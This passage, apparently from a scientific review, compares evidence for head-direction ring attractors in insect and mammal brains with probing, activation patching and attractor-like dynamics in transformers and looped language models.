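The fly's brain does not have to compute this vector average. Turner-Evans and colleagues, who used it in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, caution that they do not know how downstream circuits read the EPG neurons, or whether those circuits compute anything similar. The average reduces 16 brightness values to one angle and one strength. A downstream neuron receives input only from the cells that contact it, and it may respond to the height of the bump as well as its position. PFL3 neurons, for instance, can compare a shifted copy of the bump with a goal without any cell computing the heading as a single number.

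The same recordings show that a decoder can read nearly the same heading from two populations with different jobs. Turner-Evans and colleagues imaged the EPG neurons together with P-EN neurons, which respond to both heading and turning and are thought to push the bump around the ring. During slow turns, the two populations' bumps in the ellipsoid body were only about 2.5° apart. During the fastest turns, the P-EN bump was about 21° ahead, as expected if it drives the EPG bump. But when the researchers swapped the red and green indicators between the populations, the lead shrank to about 7°. The two indicators respond at different speeds, so the timing of decoded signals is an unreliable guide to which population drives the other.

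Researchers who scan human brains have debated for years what decoding shows. In *Decoding the Brain* (2019), Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein argue against the "decoder's dictum", the inference that if information can be decoded from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence about what the pattern represents. A classifier can exploit any statistical difference between two conditions, including differences that the brain doesn't use. Researchers often defend linear decoders by arguing that a single neuron could also weight its inputs and add them. This shows that a neuron could read the information, but leaves open whether any neuron does.

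In *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) looked for evidence that the brain uses decodable information, without intervening on brain activity. They trained classifiers to identify object categories from brain scans, then measured how far each object's activity pattern lay from the classifier's boundary. If people rely on a region's activity to categorise objects, they should respond faster to objects whose patterns in that region lie farther from the boundary. Category was decodable throughout the visual brain, but only some of those signals predicted behaviour, most strongly in the anterior ventral temporal cortex. This is a better test of use than decoding alone, but the evidence is still correlational. An object that is easy to see might produce both a distinctive pattern and a quick response, even if the response does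 not depend on that pattern.

### Probes and their controls

Researchers who probe artificial networks can record every unit's activation exactly, on as many inputs as they like. They run inputs through a network with fixed weights, save the activations at one layer and position, and label each example with the variable of interest. They fit a probe to predict the label from the activations on part of the data, and its accuracy on the rest measures how decodable the variable is.

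A probe's high score may reflect what the probe has learned more than what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. They then subtracted accuracy on this control from accuracy on a real linguistic task and called the difference selectivity. On ELMo, a language model, probes with a hidden layer identified parts of speech well but also memorised random labels well, so their high scores were weak evidence about how ELMo organises grammar.

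A selective probe can still detect a variable that doesn't help the network with its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property, such as tense, could not help with the task. Probes recovered such properties even when the researchers distributed them through the data as random noise. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. These models were small by today's standards, and neither paper traced the information through to the output, but two more recent studies do.

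### Counting objects

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the patch tokens for the final classification. Huang and Chang fine-tuned a 12-layer model to count black squares and rectangles on 1,000 synthetic images, each with one to ten objects, until it made no mistakes on the training or test images.

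They then trained linear probes to read the count from single tokens and used activation patching to see which tokens could change the model's answer.

| Token and depth | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does patching the token change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object, early layers | Poorly | Yes, when it adds or removes an object |
| Object, middle layers | Only roughly | Yes, even if both images contain that object |
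| Object, final layers | Yes, above 90% | No |
| CLS, middle layers | Yes, above 90% | No |
| CLS, final layers | Yes | Yes |

Huang and Chang used two images that both contain a square, one of which also contains a rectangle. They copied the square's middle-layer activation from the two-object image into the run on the one-object image, and the answer changed from 1 to 2. The square is the same in both images, so its token must have contained some information about the rest of the scene. That information was imprecise. In one test with a four-object image, patching in a single object's token raised the answer from 1 only to 2, and adding one or two more objects' tokens never brought it to 4. Huang and Chang report similar patterns across 20 pairs of images.

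Some of the mismatch is to be expected. A standard vision transformer classifies from the CLS token, so by the last layer the object tokens can have almost no effect on the output, whatever they contain. The failed patches to the CLS token in the middle layers do not establish that the model ignores the count held there, because later layers keep writing to that token and may restore the original count from the unpatched objects.

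The low probe scores in earlier layers may be partly due to limited training data. Huang and Chang had only 750 training images, which is few for a probe that reads a vector of 768 numbers per token. Yet the same number of images was enough for accurate probes in the final layers, so the count seems to be in a less accessible form earlier on. These results all come from one trained model.

### Extracting a digit

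Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, chose a task with a known formula. The network receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and must give the digit at that position when N is written in base B:

answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For example, 500 in base 7 is 1313. For the second digit from the right, D is 1. Dividing 500 by 7¹ gives about 71.4, which rounds down to 71, and the remainder after dividing 71 by 7 is 1.

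Three ten-layer transformers were trained from scratch on values of N up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. They answered 99.83% of questions correctly on combinations of N and base held out of training.

Linear probes recovered every step of the formula. Darade and Thorat scored them by R², where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. At the token for D, the probes reached 1.00 for B^D and 0.96 for the quotient, both before and after rounding. Late in the network, at an output token, they reached 0.94 for the answer. A linear regression on N, B and D reached only 0.25 for B^D and 0.50 for the quotients, so a linear combination of the raw inputs could not explain the probes' scores. The network appeared to work through the formula at the token for D and then pass the result on.

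A control by Darade and Thorat already weakened that interpretation. They also probed untrained networks with random weights and found that the intermediate steps were substantially decodable there too, in some cases nearly as much as after training. This is likely because even random attention mixes the digits of N and B into the position that holds D, so a linear probe has many combinations of them to use. Training improved the scores, but for the quotients it closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect one.

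The researchers tested what information the output tokens use from the token for D by replacing that information with its counterpart from a second prompt and changing nothing else in the network. No answers changed when the second prompt differed only in N or only in B. The quotient depends on both, so answers should have changed if the output had been using a quotient from the token for D. When the second prompt differed only in D, 99.84% of the answers switched to the correct answers for that prompt. The output therefore uses only the digit position from this route.

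The layers where the output tokens need to attend to D also don't fit the staged story well. Probe scores for the quotients peaked after layer 2, counting from 0. When Darade and Thorat stopped the output tokens from attending to D in layers 4 to 9, accuracy stayed at 99.75%, but blocking that attention in just layers 0 and 1 cut accuracy to 73%. They also searched for a smaller set of attention links that could do the task and found that about a fifth of the candidate links were enough for 93% accuracy. In that circuit, N, B and D travelled mostly separately until they reached the output tokens.

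This is a cleaner dissociation than the one in the counting model, because each replacement changed a single variable along a single route and the formula specified the expected effect. It is also narrow, because Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output tokens combine their three inputs, so the network may still compute a quotient there. They refuted only the account the probes had suggested, in which the network computes the quotient at the token for D and passes it to the output.

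### When the wording outruns the evidence

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often describe such results in stronger terms than their methods allow. They sort claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. The lowest rung is association, or whether A correlates with B. The next is intervention, or whether changing A changes B. The highest is the counterfactual, or whether B would have been different for a particular input if A had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one.

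The main example is refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request. Suppose a probe predicts refusal from the activations at some layer. A researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there, because some other feature in an earlier layer might produce both the activations and the refusal.

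To estimate how common the mismatch is, Joshi and colleagues had a language model extract 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and place each claim's method and wording on the ladder. In 53.5% of cases, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. Most of these were one rung too high, typically a patching result described as "the circuit" for some behaviour. Another 23 were two rungs too high, such as a probing result reported as "the model encodes X". Those 23 made up nearly two thirds of the 36 claims that rested on observation alone.

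These figures depend on treating "encodes" and "represents" as words for the top rung. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only "can be decoded from", as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, and the most permissive of Baker and colleagues' three levels would allow that use. When Joshi and colleagues excused conventional phrases, the rate fell to 47%. Seven language models coded the same claims separately and agreed only moderately. The survey is reasonable evidence that the field's wording is ambiguous, but it doesn't measure how many conclusions are wrong.

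Counterfactuals are also easier to test in an artificial network than in an animal. A researcher can rerun a model on exactly the same prompt with one activation changed and see what would have happened, but can't return a fly to exactly the same state and repeat the trial. In both, showing that no other component could have done the same job remains hard.

### What decoding is good for

Researchers often use decoding to find something worth testing. Darade and Thorat say they got a definite hypothesis from their probes, and they used it to choose which route to interfere with and which variables to swap. In the fly, Seelig and Jayaraman had to observe the bump before anyone could try to move it to a chosen position.

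Failure to decode a variable is weak evidence that it is absent. The variable may be in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the researcher may have too little data. Huang and Chang's middle-layer object tokens would have looked unimportant with probes alone, although patching them changed the answer. The experiment may also fail to bring the variable out. Taube and colleagues could not classify 142 of their 239 cells as head-direction cells or as cells tied to the theta rhythm, and most of the 142 had no clear spatial preference. But the rats only looked for food in a plain cylinder, and some of the cells might respond in a richer setting.

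A recording can also fail to show a variable that is present. When Seelig and Jayaraman's flies stood still in the dark, the calcium signal sometimes became very weak. Once a fly began to walk again, the bump reappeared in the wedges that matched its last heading. Someone who saw only the images from the pause could easily have concluded that the fly had lost track of its direction.

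## Recordings without informative input: does the system hold the state by itself?

When Seelig and Jayaraman's flies started walking again after a pause in the dark, the bump was back at their last heading. Nothing in their surroundings could have put it there, so the nervous system must have stored that heading.

Khona and Fiete's invariance criterion uses the same reasoning for the order among the cells. If that order persists when the senses supply no information about direction, the nervous system is producing it.

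Without informative input, the bump may stay where it was, which shows that the system remembers a heading. Pauses in darkness test for this memory. The bump may instead wander while cells with similar preferred directions keep firing together, which shows only that the system keeps its activity in the form of a bump. Sleep recordings mostly test for this second property.

### Head-direction cells during sleep

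In 2015 a group at New York University reported recordings from seven mice that foraged in a small arena and slept for about five hours before or after. The probes picked up about eight head-direction cells at a time in the anterodorsal thalamus and, in three of the mice, about five in the postsubiculum.

The group compared pairs of cells. Two cells with preferred directions 20° apart fire together when a mouse is awake, because the head passes through both directions at nearly the same time. If that were the only reason, they would fire independently during sleep. But across more than 900 thalamic pairs, cells less than about 60° apart still tended to fire together, and cells further apart still tended not to. This was true in REM (rapid eye movement) and non-REM sleep, and for pairs with one cell in each region. A decoder trained on activity from the awake mouse could therefore assign a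 heading to the mouse's activity during sleep. That heading moved at about waking speed in REM sleep and about ten times faster in non-REM sleep.

In 2019 another group, with one member in common, reanalyzed the thalamic recordings to find the shape traced by the whole population's activity, which pairs of cells can't show. They treated the activity in each tenth of a second as a point with one coordinate per cell. They then grew a ball around every point until the balls merged. Accidental gaps between points close quickly, but the hole in the middle of a ring stays open over a wide range of ball sizes. The waking data had one such hole. Position around the ring matched the mouse's heading, although the researchers had not used the heading to find the ring. In REM sleep the points formed nearly the same ring.

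When the sleeping population's activity left the ring, it tended to move back, while movements along the ring cancelled out on average, as expected of a ring attractor. Random variation in spike counts might explain part of this return, since a fluctuation that puts one point off the ring is unlikely to recur in the next.

In non-REM sleep, the points spread over a cone. The angle around the cone still gave a heading, and the distance from the tip gave the total firing, which rose and fell. Varying an input common to all the cells in an attractor model reproduced this pattern. The invariance criterion therefore holds well for REM sleep but only partly for non-REM sleep.

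Sleep also doesn't remove all input. In one mouse, the heading represented during REM sleep typically drifted by about 42° in half a second. The variance of this drift grew 20 to 50 times faster than in a matched model in which each cell had independent noise, most of which the network removes. The researchers inferred that the circuit received random input through the pathway that normally carries turning signals.

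### Darkness, drift and a fish that cannot turn

In a waking animal, darkness removes the landmarks but leaves the sense of turning. In *Population dynamics of head-direction neurons during drift and reorientation*, Ajabi, Keinath and colleagues (2023) imaged up to 255 thalamic cells at once in three mice. The mice were on a platform inside a circular screen whose only landmark was a white stripe. The researchers switched the stripe off for two minutes, brought it back 90° away for two minutes, and repeated this four times a session.

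In the dark, the decoded heading drifted away from the real one, as expected of a ring attractor. When the stripe returned, the bump rotated to its new alignment through all the angles in between, and no second bump appeared. In Ben-Yishai and colleagues' simulations, the bump travelled like this only when the direction-dependent connections were strong, so the rotation is better evidence of an attractor than the drift.

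Even in the dark, memories of the stripe, or cues such as smells that had stayed in place, were probably still acting on the cells. After the stripe had moved, the internal heading tended to drift back towards its original alignment during the dark periods, more strongly if the mouse had seen the moved stripe for only 20 seconds. Total activity in the dark was also highest when the internal heading pointed to where the stripe had been.

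Some apparent drift may also come from tracking turns inaccurately. *Flexible cue anchoring strategies enable stable head direction coding* describes mice without vision or smell. In some sessions, their decoded heading drifted in step with their head movements. Overall, the decoded heading covered less angular distance than the head did, as if the circuit registered only part of each turn.

Head direction cells can recover their tuning without recovering their alignment with the world. In *The Neural Correlates of Spatial Disorientation in Head Direction Cells* (2022), researchers rotated unrestrained rats in the dark until the cells lost their directional tuning. When the rotation stopped, the cells quickly regained it without any visual cue, but their preferred directions were randomly offset.

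Petrucco, Lavian and colleagues (2023), in *Neural dynamics and architecture of the heading direction circuit in zebrafish*, removed more of the input. They held the heads of 31 larval fish still, so the balance organs could not signal a turn, and left the tails free to make swimming movements. They found a bump in a group of 50 to 100 hindbrain neurons that moved by about 47° in the ten seconds after a single left or right swim. When the fish did not swim, the bump stayed in place for tens of seconds.

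The researchers also calculated the heading each fish would have had if it had been free to turn. In the eight fish they compared, the bump followed this imaginary heading equally well with and without visual feedback. A copy of the command to the tail probably moves the bump. No such commands arrive between swims, so the bump's persistence during those gaps is strong evidence that the fish's brain holds the heading.

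### Does the thalamus inherit its order?

A population that merely copies an attractor's activity would also stay coordinated during sleep. This seems to happen in the medial entorhinal cortex, which receives the heading signal from the thalamus. The preprint *Coherent thalamic inputs organize head direction signal in the medial entorhinal cortex* reports that pairs of head-direction cells stayed coordinated during sleep, and that shared input from the thalamus drove part of the coordination among entorhinal cells.

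The thalamus might likewise inherit its order from the lateral mammillary nucleus, since destroying that nucleus abolishes the thalamic signal. Viejo and Peyrache (2022) recorded from both regions in *Thalamic head-direction cells are organized irrespective of their inputs*. In REM sleep, the mammillary cells were as well coordinated as in a waking mouse, so the ring that the 2019 analysis found in REM sleep could have come from them. In non-REM sleep, however, the mammillary cells often fired together regardless of their preferred directions and became less coordinated, while the thalamic cells stayed as coordinated as before.

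In September 2025 the preprint *Coherent dynamics of thalamic head-direction neurons irrespective of input* reported recording and manipulating activity along this pathway. Thalamic cells remained coherent even when their upstream inputs were decorrelated, particularly in non-REM sleep. The preprint concludes that thalamic circuits can generate and maintain coherent activity without structured input.

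This is good evidence that the thalamus does more than copy its input, but weaker evidence that it remembers a heading. Coherence means that cells with similar preferred directions fire together at each moment, and mutual suppression between dissimilar cells could produce it even if the direction they represent kept changing. In non-REM sleep the decoded heading does change about ten times faster than in waking. Thalamic cells don't excite one another directly, but they can inhibit one another through the neighbouring reticular nucleus. Some correlation may also remain in the mammillary input, and the thalamus may amplify it. The evidence so far is compatible with the idea that the mammillary loop holds the heading and the thalamus maintains the shape of the activity bump.

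### What "by itself" could mean in a transformer

A mouse's thalamus works by roughly the same rule from one moment to the next, so it makes sense to ask where its activity goes when informative input stops. Mathematicians call a system autonomous if a fixed rule and its current state determine what happens next. A standard transformer is not autonomous, because it applies different weights at each layer. It also stops after its last layer, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) puts the number of steps between 6 and about 100. An attractor describes where states end up in the long run, so the concept needs a finite-time version before it can apply to a single pass.

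Persistence is weaker evidence in a transformer than in the ring attractor model. In the ring attractor model, activity dies away unless the connections sustain it, so a lasting bump is evidence that they do. In a transformer, whatever a layer writes to the residual stream stays there by default. If a researcher writes a value into an early layer and finds it in a late one, that doesn't show that anything attracts the state or reads it.

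Autonomous dynamics has a clearer meaning where a model applies the same step repeatedly.

### Recurrent and looped models

Recurrent networks reuse their weights at every step. The heading networks trained by Cueva and colleagues, for instance, held a bump while the heading was fixed. State-space models, another family of language models, also carry a state forward from token to token. In the simplest version, the state x changes according to

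x_(t+1) = A x_t + B u_t

where u is the current token's vector and A and B are fixed matrices. With no input, the part of x that lies along an eigenvector of A shrinks if the eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size, grows if it is larger, and keeps its size if it is exactly 1. The model can therefore remember a quantity for a long time. But this update alone can't make a ring attractor, because if something doubles the state, it stays twice as large as it would have been, and nothing brings it back to a standard size. Ring attractors need a nonlinearity for that, such as the rule that neurons cannot fire at negative rates. Many current state-space models let the matrices depend on the token, but within each layer the update is still linear in the state.

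Looped transformers pass their state through the same stack of layers several times before producing a token. Many also feed the prompt back in at every loop, which researchers call input injection. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models on 256 mathematics problems and measured how far each state lay from the state after 128 loops. In Huginn, Parcae and a retrofitted version of Llama, the distance shrank rapidly. In Ouro, which has no input injection, the state kept drifting.

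*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical test of whether such a model has settled. Normally, each loop on a new token reads what the earlier tokens stored at the same loop. The test makes every loop read what they stored at the final loop instead, which should make little difference if the earlier tokens have settled. This substitution barely changes Huginn's accuracy on mathematics problems, but Ouro's collapses. The accuracy of a model that Huang and colleagues trained at a single fixed depth falls from 50.6% to 21.2%.

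Huginn starts from a random state and approaches a point that depends on the prompt, so the starting state matters less and less. This is close to attraction in the strict sense, but it is a poor model of memory. A ring attractor has many resting states and its history determines which one it occupies, whereas in looped models that settle, the prompt largely determines the resting state. These models resemble the readout described earlier, which returned to 90° because its input put it there.

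The largest Lyapunov exponent quantifies this difference. It is the average rate at which nearby states separate. Near a stable resting point it is negative, because all small differences die out. In an ideal ring attractor at rest it is zero, because two bumps at different headings stay the same distance apart, while differences in shape still die out. A negative value is a sign that the system loses information about its starting state.

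The nearest equivalent of a sleep recording would be to remove the injected prompt from a trained model partway through its loops. Blayney and colleagues made a related comparison in untrained 12-layer networks. With injection most of the designs settled, and without it none did. They explain this in part with the update

x_(t+1) = A x_t + B e + nonlinear terms

where e is the injected prompt. Without injection, A is the identity matrix, so the old state simply carries over. In three retrofitted models after training, the largest eigenvalue of A was about 0.5 in size. At that rate, the linear part alone would reduce a disturbance to about 3% in five loops. The comparison suggests that these networks settle with the help of their input, whereas the thalamus keeps its ring when informative input has gone. Training might still produce a network that settles without injection.

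*LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) sets out a stricter test. The model repeatedly applies Rule 30, a simple rule for updating a row of bits. At one loop, the experimenter rotates each token's state by a chosen angle in a random direction without changing its length. The model then runs to loop 60, and the experimenter decodes the bits at every loop. This tests whether the model returns to valid computation or settles into a stable but wrong state. To pass, the model must remove the disturbance without erasing the current row, much as a ring attractor must restore the bump's shape without moving it.

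### The loop through generated text

Text generation is also a loop, because each token a model produces becomes part of its next input. Models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase. Farid found that in GPT-2 and Pythia, the chance of escaping the repetition depends on the sampling temperature, which sets how random the choice of token is. This dependence is like that of a particle's escape from a well on heat. The barrier to escape grows as the repetition continues and then levels off.

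A repetition loop behaves like an attractor, but the repeated phrase is stored in the text. Farid designed three controllers that adjust the sampling to break such loops. They removed exact repetitions, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Farid attributes this to the controllers changing the randomness of the sampling while the repeated phrase stays in the context.

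*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) analyses a smooth version of the loop. It proves that nearby states converge if the temperature is high enough, so the system forgets the differences between them, and shows that cycles and chaos are possible under other conditions. *Chaos in reason* (2026) follows small disturbances through a model's layers and its generated reasoning and reports signatures of chaos, with nearby trajectories moving apart. Where small errors grow, attractor dynamics can't be protecting the state, though the information could still be in the text the model has written.

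### Disturbing a single pass

Researchers have also looked for attractor-like behaviour within one pass of a standard transformer. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) used pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very". They took the last token's activation after the first layer, shifted it in small steps from its value in one prompt to its value in the other, and measured how far the final layer's activation moved.

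For dissimilar prompts, the final activation hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper with training. In untrained models, the activation changed at a nearly constant rate. Several other model families showed similar results, but Gemma did not.

The curve shows that the final state is insensitive to small early changes, but this isn't enough to show an attractor, because rounding gives the same curve. Rounding turns both 0.2 and 0.3 into 0 in one step, without any gradual return. To find out whether a transformer's state returns gradually, researchers have to follow it through the layers.

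Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, tested Llama 3.1 8B with a single prompt. They found the two directions in which the residual stream varied most, laid a grid over the plane they define, and replaced the model's state with the state at each grid point. After replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the states moved back towards their normal path. After replacements at layer 0, they often ended up far from it, and at layer 31 the effect was even stronger. According to the abstract, the attractor-like behaviour occurs in the lower layers, but these results better support placing it in the middle layers.

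Fernando and Guitchounts call what they saw a "pseudo-attractor", and their caution is justified. Each replacement kept only two of the state's 4,096 dimensions and set the rest to their average, so the model started from a very unnatural state. They measured the return mainly in the same two-dimensional plane. Later layers may also have fetched the lost information again from earlier words in the prompt. In that case, the input would be restoring the state, as a visible landmark does when it pulls a bump back into place.

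Growth of the residual stream can also look like recovery. Suppose a disturbance has length 1 when the stream has length 10, and the stream grows to length 100 by the last layer. The disturbance falls from 10% of the stream's length to 1%, although no layer has removed any of it. Layers rescale the stream before they read it, so the disturbance also affects them less. This is a practical concern because Fernando and Guitchounts found that activations grew through the layers.

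Farid's measurements in Pythia models are harder to reconcile with a strict attractor. Training made each layer stretch small disturbances more. It also made the directions that successive layers stretch less aligned, which limits how much the stretching builds up. The evidence for attraction is therefore stronger in looped models than within a single pass of a standard transformer.

### Using a state without maintaining it

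An animal or a model can use a representation without maintaining it by attractor dynamics. PFL3 neurons steer the fly but don't seem to hold its heading. Darade and Thorat's digit-extraction network had only ten layers and no loop, yet it used the digit position it received along one route.

The same may be true of some head-direction cells. *Non-rhythmic head-direction cells in the parahippocampal region* (Kornienko, Latuske and colleagues, 2018) reports mouse cells that encode heading but are not constrained by attractor dynamics. These cells do not fire in step with the brain's theta rhythm, and moving the visual landmarks changed their tuning more than it changed the tuning of rhythmic cells. Other neurons might still use their output, perhaps to relate heading to what the mouse can see.

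Conversely, a state can persist without affecting anything else. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* gives an exact example. If an experimenter adds the same constant to every number in a token's state, a residual stream that carries its full value forward keeps that constant forever. But each layer subtracts the average before it reads the state, so the constant never affects a decoded bit. The constant's value at one loop still determines its value at the next, which technically satisfies the definition of "used by the dynamics". In a transformer, that definition should also require that some later component reads the state.

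Attractor dynamics is one way to keep information available after its source has gone. The head-direction system needs some way to do this because an animal has to know its heading between landmarks, so the sleep and darkness recordings bear directly on what the system does. A language model can often attend to the prompt again instead, or carry a value along the residual stream for the few layers that need it. The absence of an attractor is therefore evidence against the model using a representation only if the task requires the information to outlast its source and survive disturbances.

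## Writing a new state into the circuit: does the circuit keep it?

Recordings in sleep and darkness show that the brain can hold a heading without sensory input, but they don't show which neurons hold it. The fly's EPG neurons might only be copying a bump that another population maintains. To find out, an experimenter can move the bump in the EPG neurons and then leave the circuit alone. If the EPG neurons are only copying, the old heading should return within a fraction of a second.

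### An artificial bump in the fly's compass

Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested this in flies whose EPG neurons contained both the calcium indicator GCaMP and CsChrimson, a protein that lets light excite the cell. They glued each fly to a pin so that it could beat its wings but not turn, and fixed its head under a microscope. A camera tracked the wing strokes to detect which way the fly was trying to turn, and the scene on a surrounding screen rotated to match.

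The bump followed the scene and persisted in darkness. In the dark, it seldom followed the fly's attempted turns, although it does in walking flies. Kim and colleagues suggest this was because tethering deprived the flies of normal feedback from the halteres, small organs behind the wings that sense rotation. This happened to suit the experiment, because very little heading information reached the ring in the dark.

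One laser both imaged and stimulated the neurons. It scanned the ring in lines that alternated between weak light for imaging and much stronger light for stimulation. The stronger light was on only while the beam crossed a small chosen patch. At the start of each trial, the fly steered with a bright vertical bar in view. The researchers then removed the bar, stimulated one of eight positions on the ring for about a second, and kept recording in darkness.

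A new bump formed where the laser was stimulating, and the old one shrank and disappeared. When the stimulation stopped, the new bump settled at about the brightness of a natural one. It then stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away. The same laser had no such effect in flies without CsChrimson.

CsChrimson switches off slowly and held the bump near the stimulated spot for about another half second, so Kim and colleagues analysed that period separately. If the bump were a readout, it would have returned to the old heading within about 0.3 seconds after that period. The artificial bump lasted much longer.

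### One winner, and how it moves

The old bump could have disappeared because EPG neurons suppress one another through the circuit's connections, or a strong new bump might have blocked the sensory input that had been sustaining the old one. To test this, Kim and colleagues stimulated two spots at once, keeping one at a fixed laser power and trying 18 powers at the other. Above some threshold power, stimulating the second spot always suppressed the bump at the first. Blocked sensory input could not explain this, because the laser was still exciting the neurons at the first spot directly.

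A winner-take-all circuit would also pass this test. In such a circuit, every unit suppresses all the others equally, and neighbours have no special connection. The circuit can hold an imposed bump, but when noise dislodges it, the bump should vanish or reappear at an unrelated position. In a ring attractor, neighbours excite each other, so noise moves the bump in small steps.

Kim and colleagues followed the bump for three seconds after stimulation and measured how far it moved from each half second to the next. Most movements were short, and in significantly more than half of the trials the bump drifted instead of jumping. This is good evidence against random jumps but weaker evidence against vanishing, because they discarded as too noisy any trial in which they saw no bump at some point in the first 1.5 seconds.

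Some circuits do jump to a different state when disturbed. Khona and Fiete describe a premotor area in mice that settles into one of two states while the animal waits to respond. When researchers briefly silence the area during the wait, its activity either recovers or switches to the other state. If it switches, the mouse makes the wrong choice.

### Local or global excitation

The cosine connections in the earlier equation are only one way to build a ring attractor. Kim and colleagues call that design the global model, because connection strength varies smoothly all the way around the ring. In their local model, each neuron excites only its near neighbours, and inhibition is the same everywhere. Both models hold a single bump in the dark, so we can't tell them apart by persistence, but they differ in how much input it takes to make the bump jump.

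In the ring with J1 = 4, the total input to a neuron at an angle *d* from the bump's peak is A cos *d*, where A is the bump's height. At 90° this is zero, so the neuron is at its firing threshold. At 180° it is −A, so a light has to supply input equal to the bump's full height before the neuron fires. A jump to the far side should therefore need stronger light than a shorter jump. In the local model, all neurons outside the bump are equally far below threshold, so the strength needed shouldn't depend on distance.

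To measure the threshold, Kim and colleagues first placed the bump by stimulating a wedge 22.5° wide with light for two to three seconds. They then switched the light to another wedge, 90° or 180° away, and varied its power. The lowest power that made the bump jump did not differ significantly between the two distances (p = 0.10). They also found no significant differences in a further experiment that added a distance of 135°.

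The researchers also estimated how strong the input was by comparing the brightness of the stimulated bump with that of a natural one. In the global model, a jump required the stimulated bump to be more than twice as high as normal, while in the local model less than twice was enough, which matched the measurements. Models between these two extremes fitted the data only if their connections were narrow.

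The evidence for local excitation is reasonable, but weaker than the evidence that the bump persists. A non-significant difference in about ten flies doesn't show that the thresholds are equal, and brightness is an indirect measure of input. Kim and colleagues also studied how the bump responds when the visual scene suddenly shifts, and the global model could match those data under some assumptions about the input.

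### What the artificial bump established

Changing the activity of EPG neurons changed the heading that the circuit then held, so these neurons do not merely mirror another circuit. The experiment also ruled out the possibility that each cell just keeps firing on its own once excited. In that case, the old bump would have persisted alongside the new one, and neither would have drifted to neighbouring cells.

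The experiment did not show that the EPG neurons generate the attractor by themselves, because an imposed heading would also persist if they were upstream of the attractor. Suppose a second ring, outside the microscope's view, holds the heading, and the EPG neurons both drive this ring and receive its output. One second of stimulation would move the hidden ring's bump, which would then send the new heading back to the EPG neurons. The images would look the same in either case. Kim and colleagues describe the EPG neurons as "an important component" of the ring attractor and expect it to include other cell types.

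The experiment also did not test whether the compass updates a written heading when the fly turns, which is part of its normal operation. If the written heading is 180° and the fly turns by 30°, the bump should move to 210°. The researchers could not check this in the dark, because the bump seldom followed turns during tethered flight.

The evidence about behaviour is less clear. According to the main text, stimulation did not significantly perturb the fly's behaviour, but the supplementary experiment it cites had a different result. In that experiment, the bar stayed visible and the stimulation lasted 2.5 seconds. Flies turned significantly more in 47 trials with stimulation than in 98 control periods without it (p = 0.0002), and their turning varied more when the bump had moved further.

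More turning alone does not show that the flies were steering by the new heading, because their turns would also have to match the direction and size of the bump's shift. The control periods had no laser stimulation, so the flies may have been partly reacting to the stimulation itself. The study therefore established that the circuit's dynamics use the heading in the EPG neurons, but not that the flies' behaviour does. Later experiments tested this by predicting which way a fly would turn.

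### Adding up pulses in the mouse hypothalamus

Researchers have since tested whether a mammalian circuit builds on a state they write into it. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) recorded from neurons in a small region involved in aggression. The activity behaved roughly like a line attractor, in which the resting states form a line, as in the circuit that holds the eyes still. Position along the line correlated with how aggressive the mouse was.

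The recordings could not show whether the region generated this activity or received it from elsewhere. To test this, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues stimulated the neurons directly in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (2024). A mouse can't fight with its head fixed under a microscope, so they let head-fixed mice watch another mouse attack. About 70% of the neurons that contribute to the line attractor when a mouse fights also contribute when it watches.

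The researchers fitted a statistical model to each mouse's activity and found two main dimensions, one slow and one fast. Activity along the slow dimension, which corresponds to the line attractor, built up and persisted, while activity along the fast one rose briefly and faded. They then removed the other mice and used light to activate five neurons at a time, chosen from those that contributed most to one dimension. Each pulse lasted two seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses.

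When the researchers activated slow-dimension neurons in eight mice, each of the first three pulses pushed activity further along the line, after which it stopped climbing. Activity fell slowly between pulses but did not return to where it had started. When they activated fast-dimension neurons in seven mice, activity returned to baseline after each pulse. This comparison is more informative than persistence alone because a slow indicator or a light-sensitive protein that stays on too long would have prolonged activity in both groups.

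The two kinds of stimulation also worked together as an attractor model predicts. Vinograd and colleagues first moved the activity along the line, then pushed it off the line by activating fast-dimension neurons. The activity returned to its new position on the line, not to the original baseline. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reported a similar result in female mice. After brief inhibition of the same region, activity returned to the nearest point on the line.

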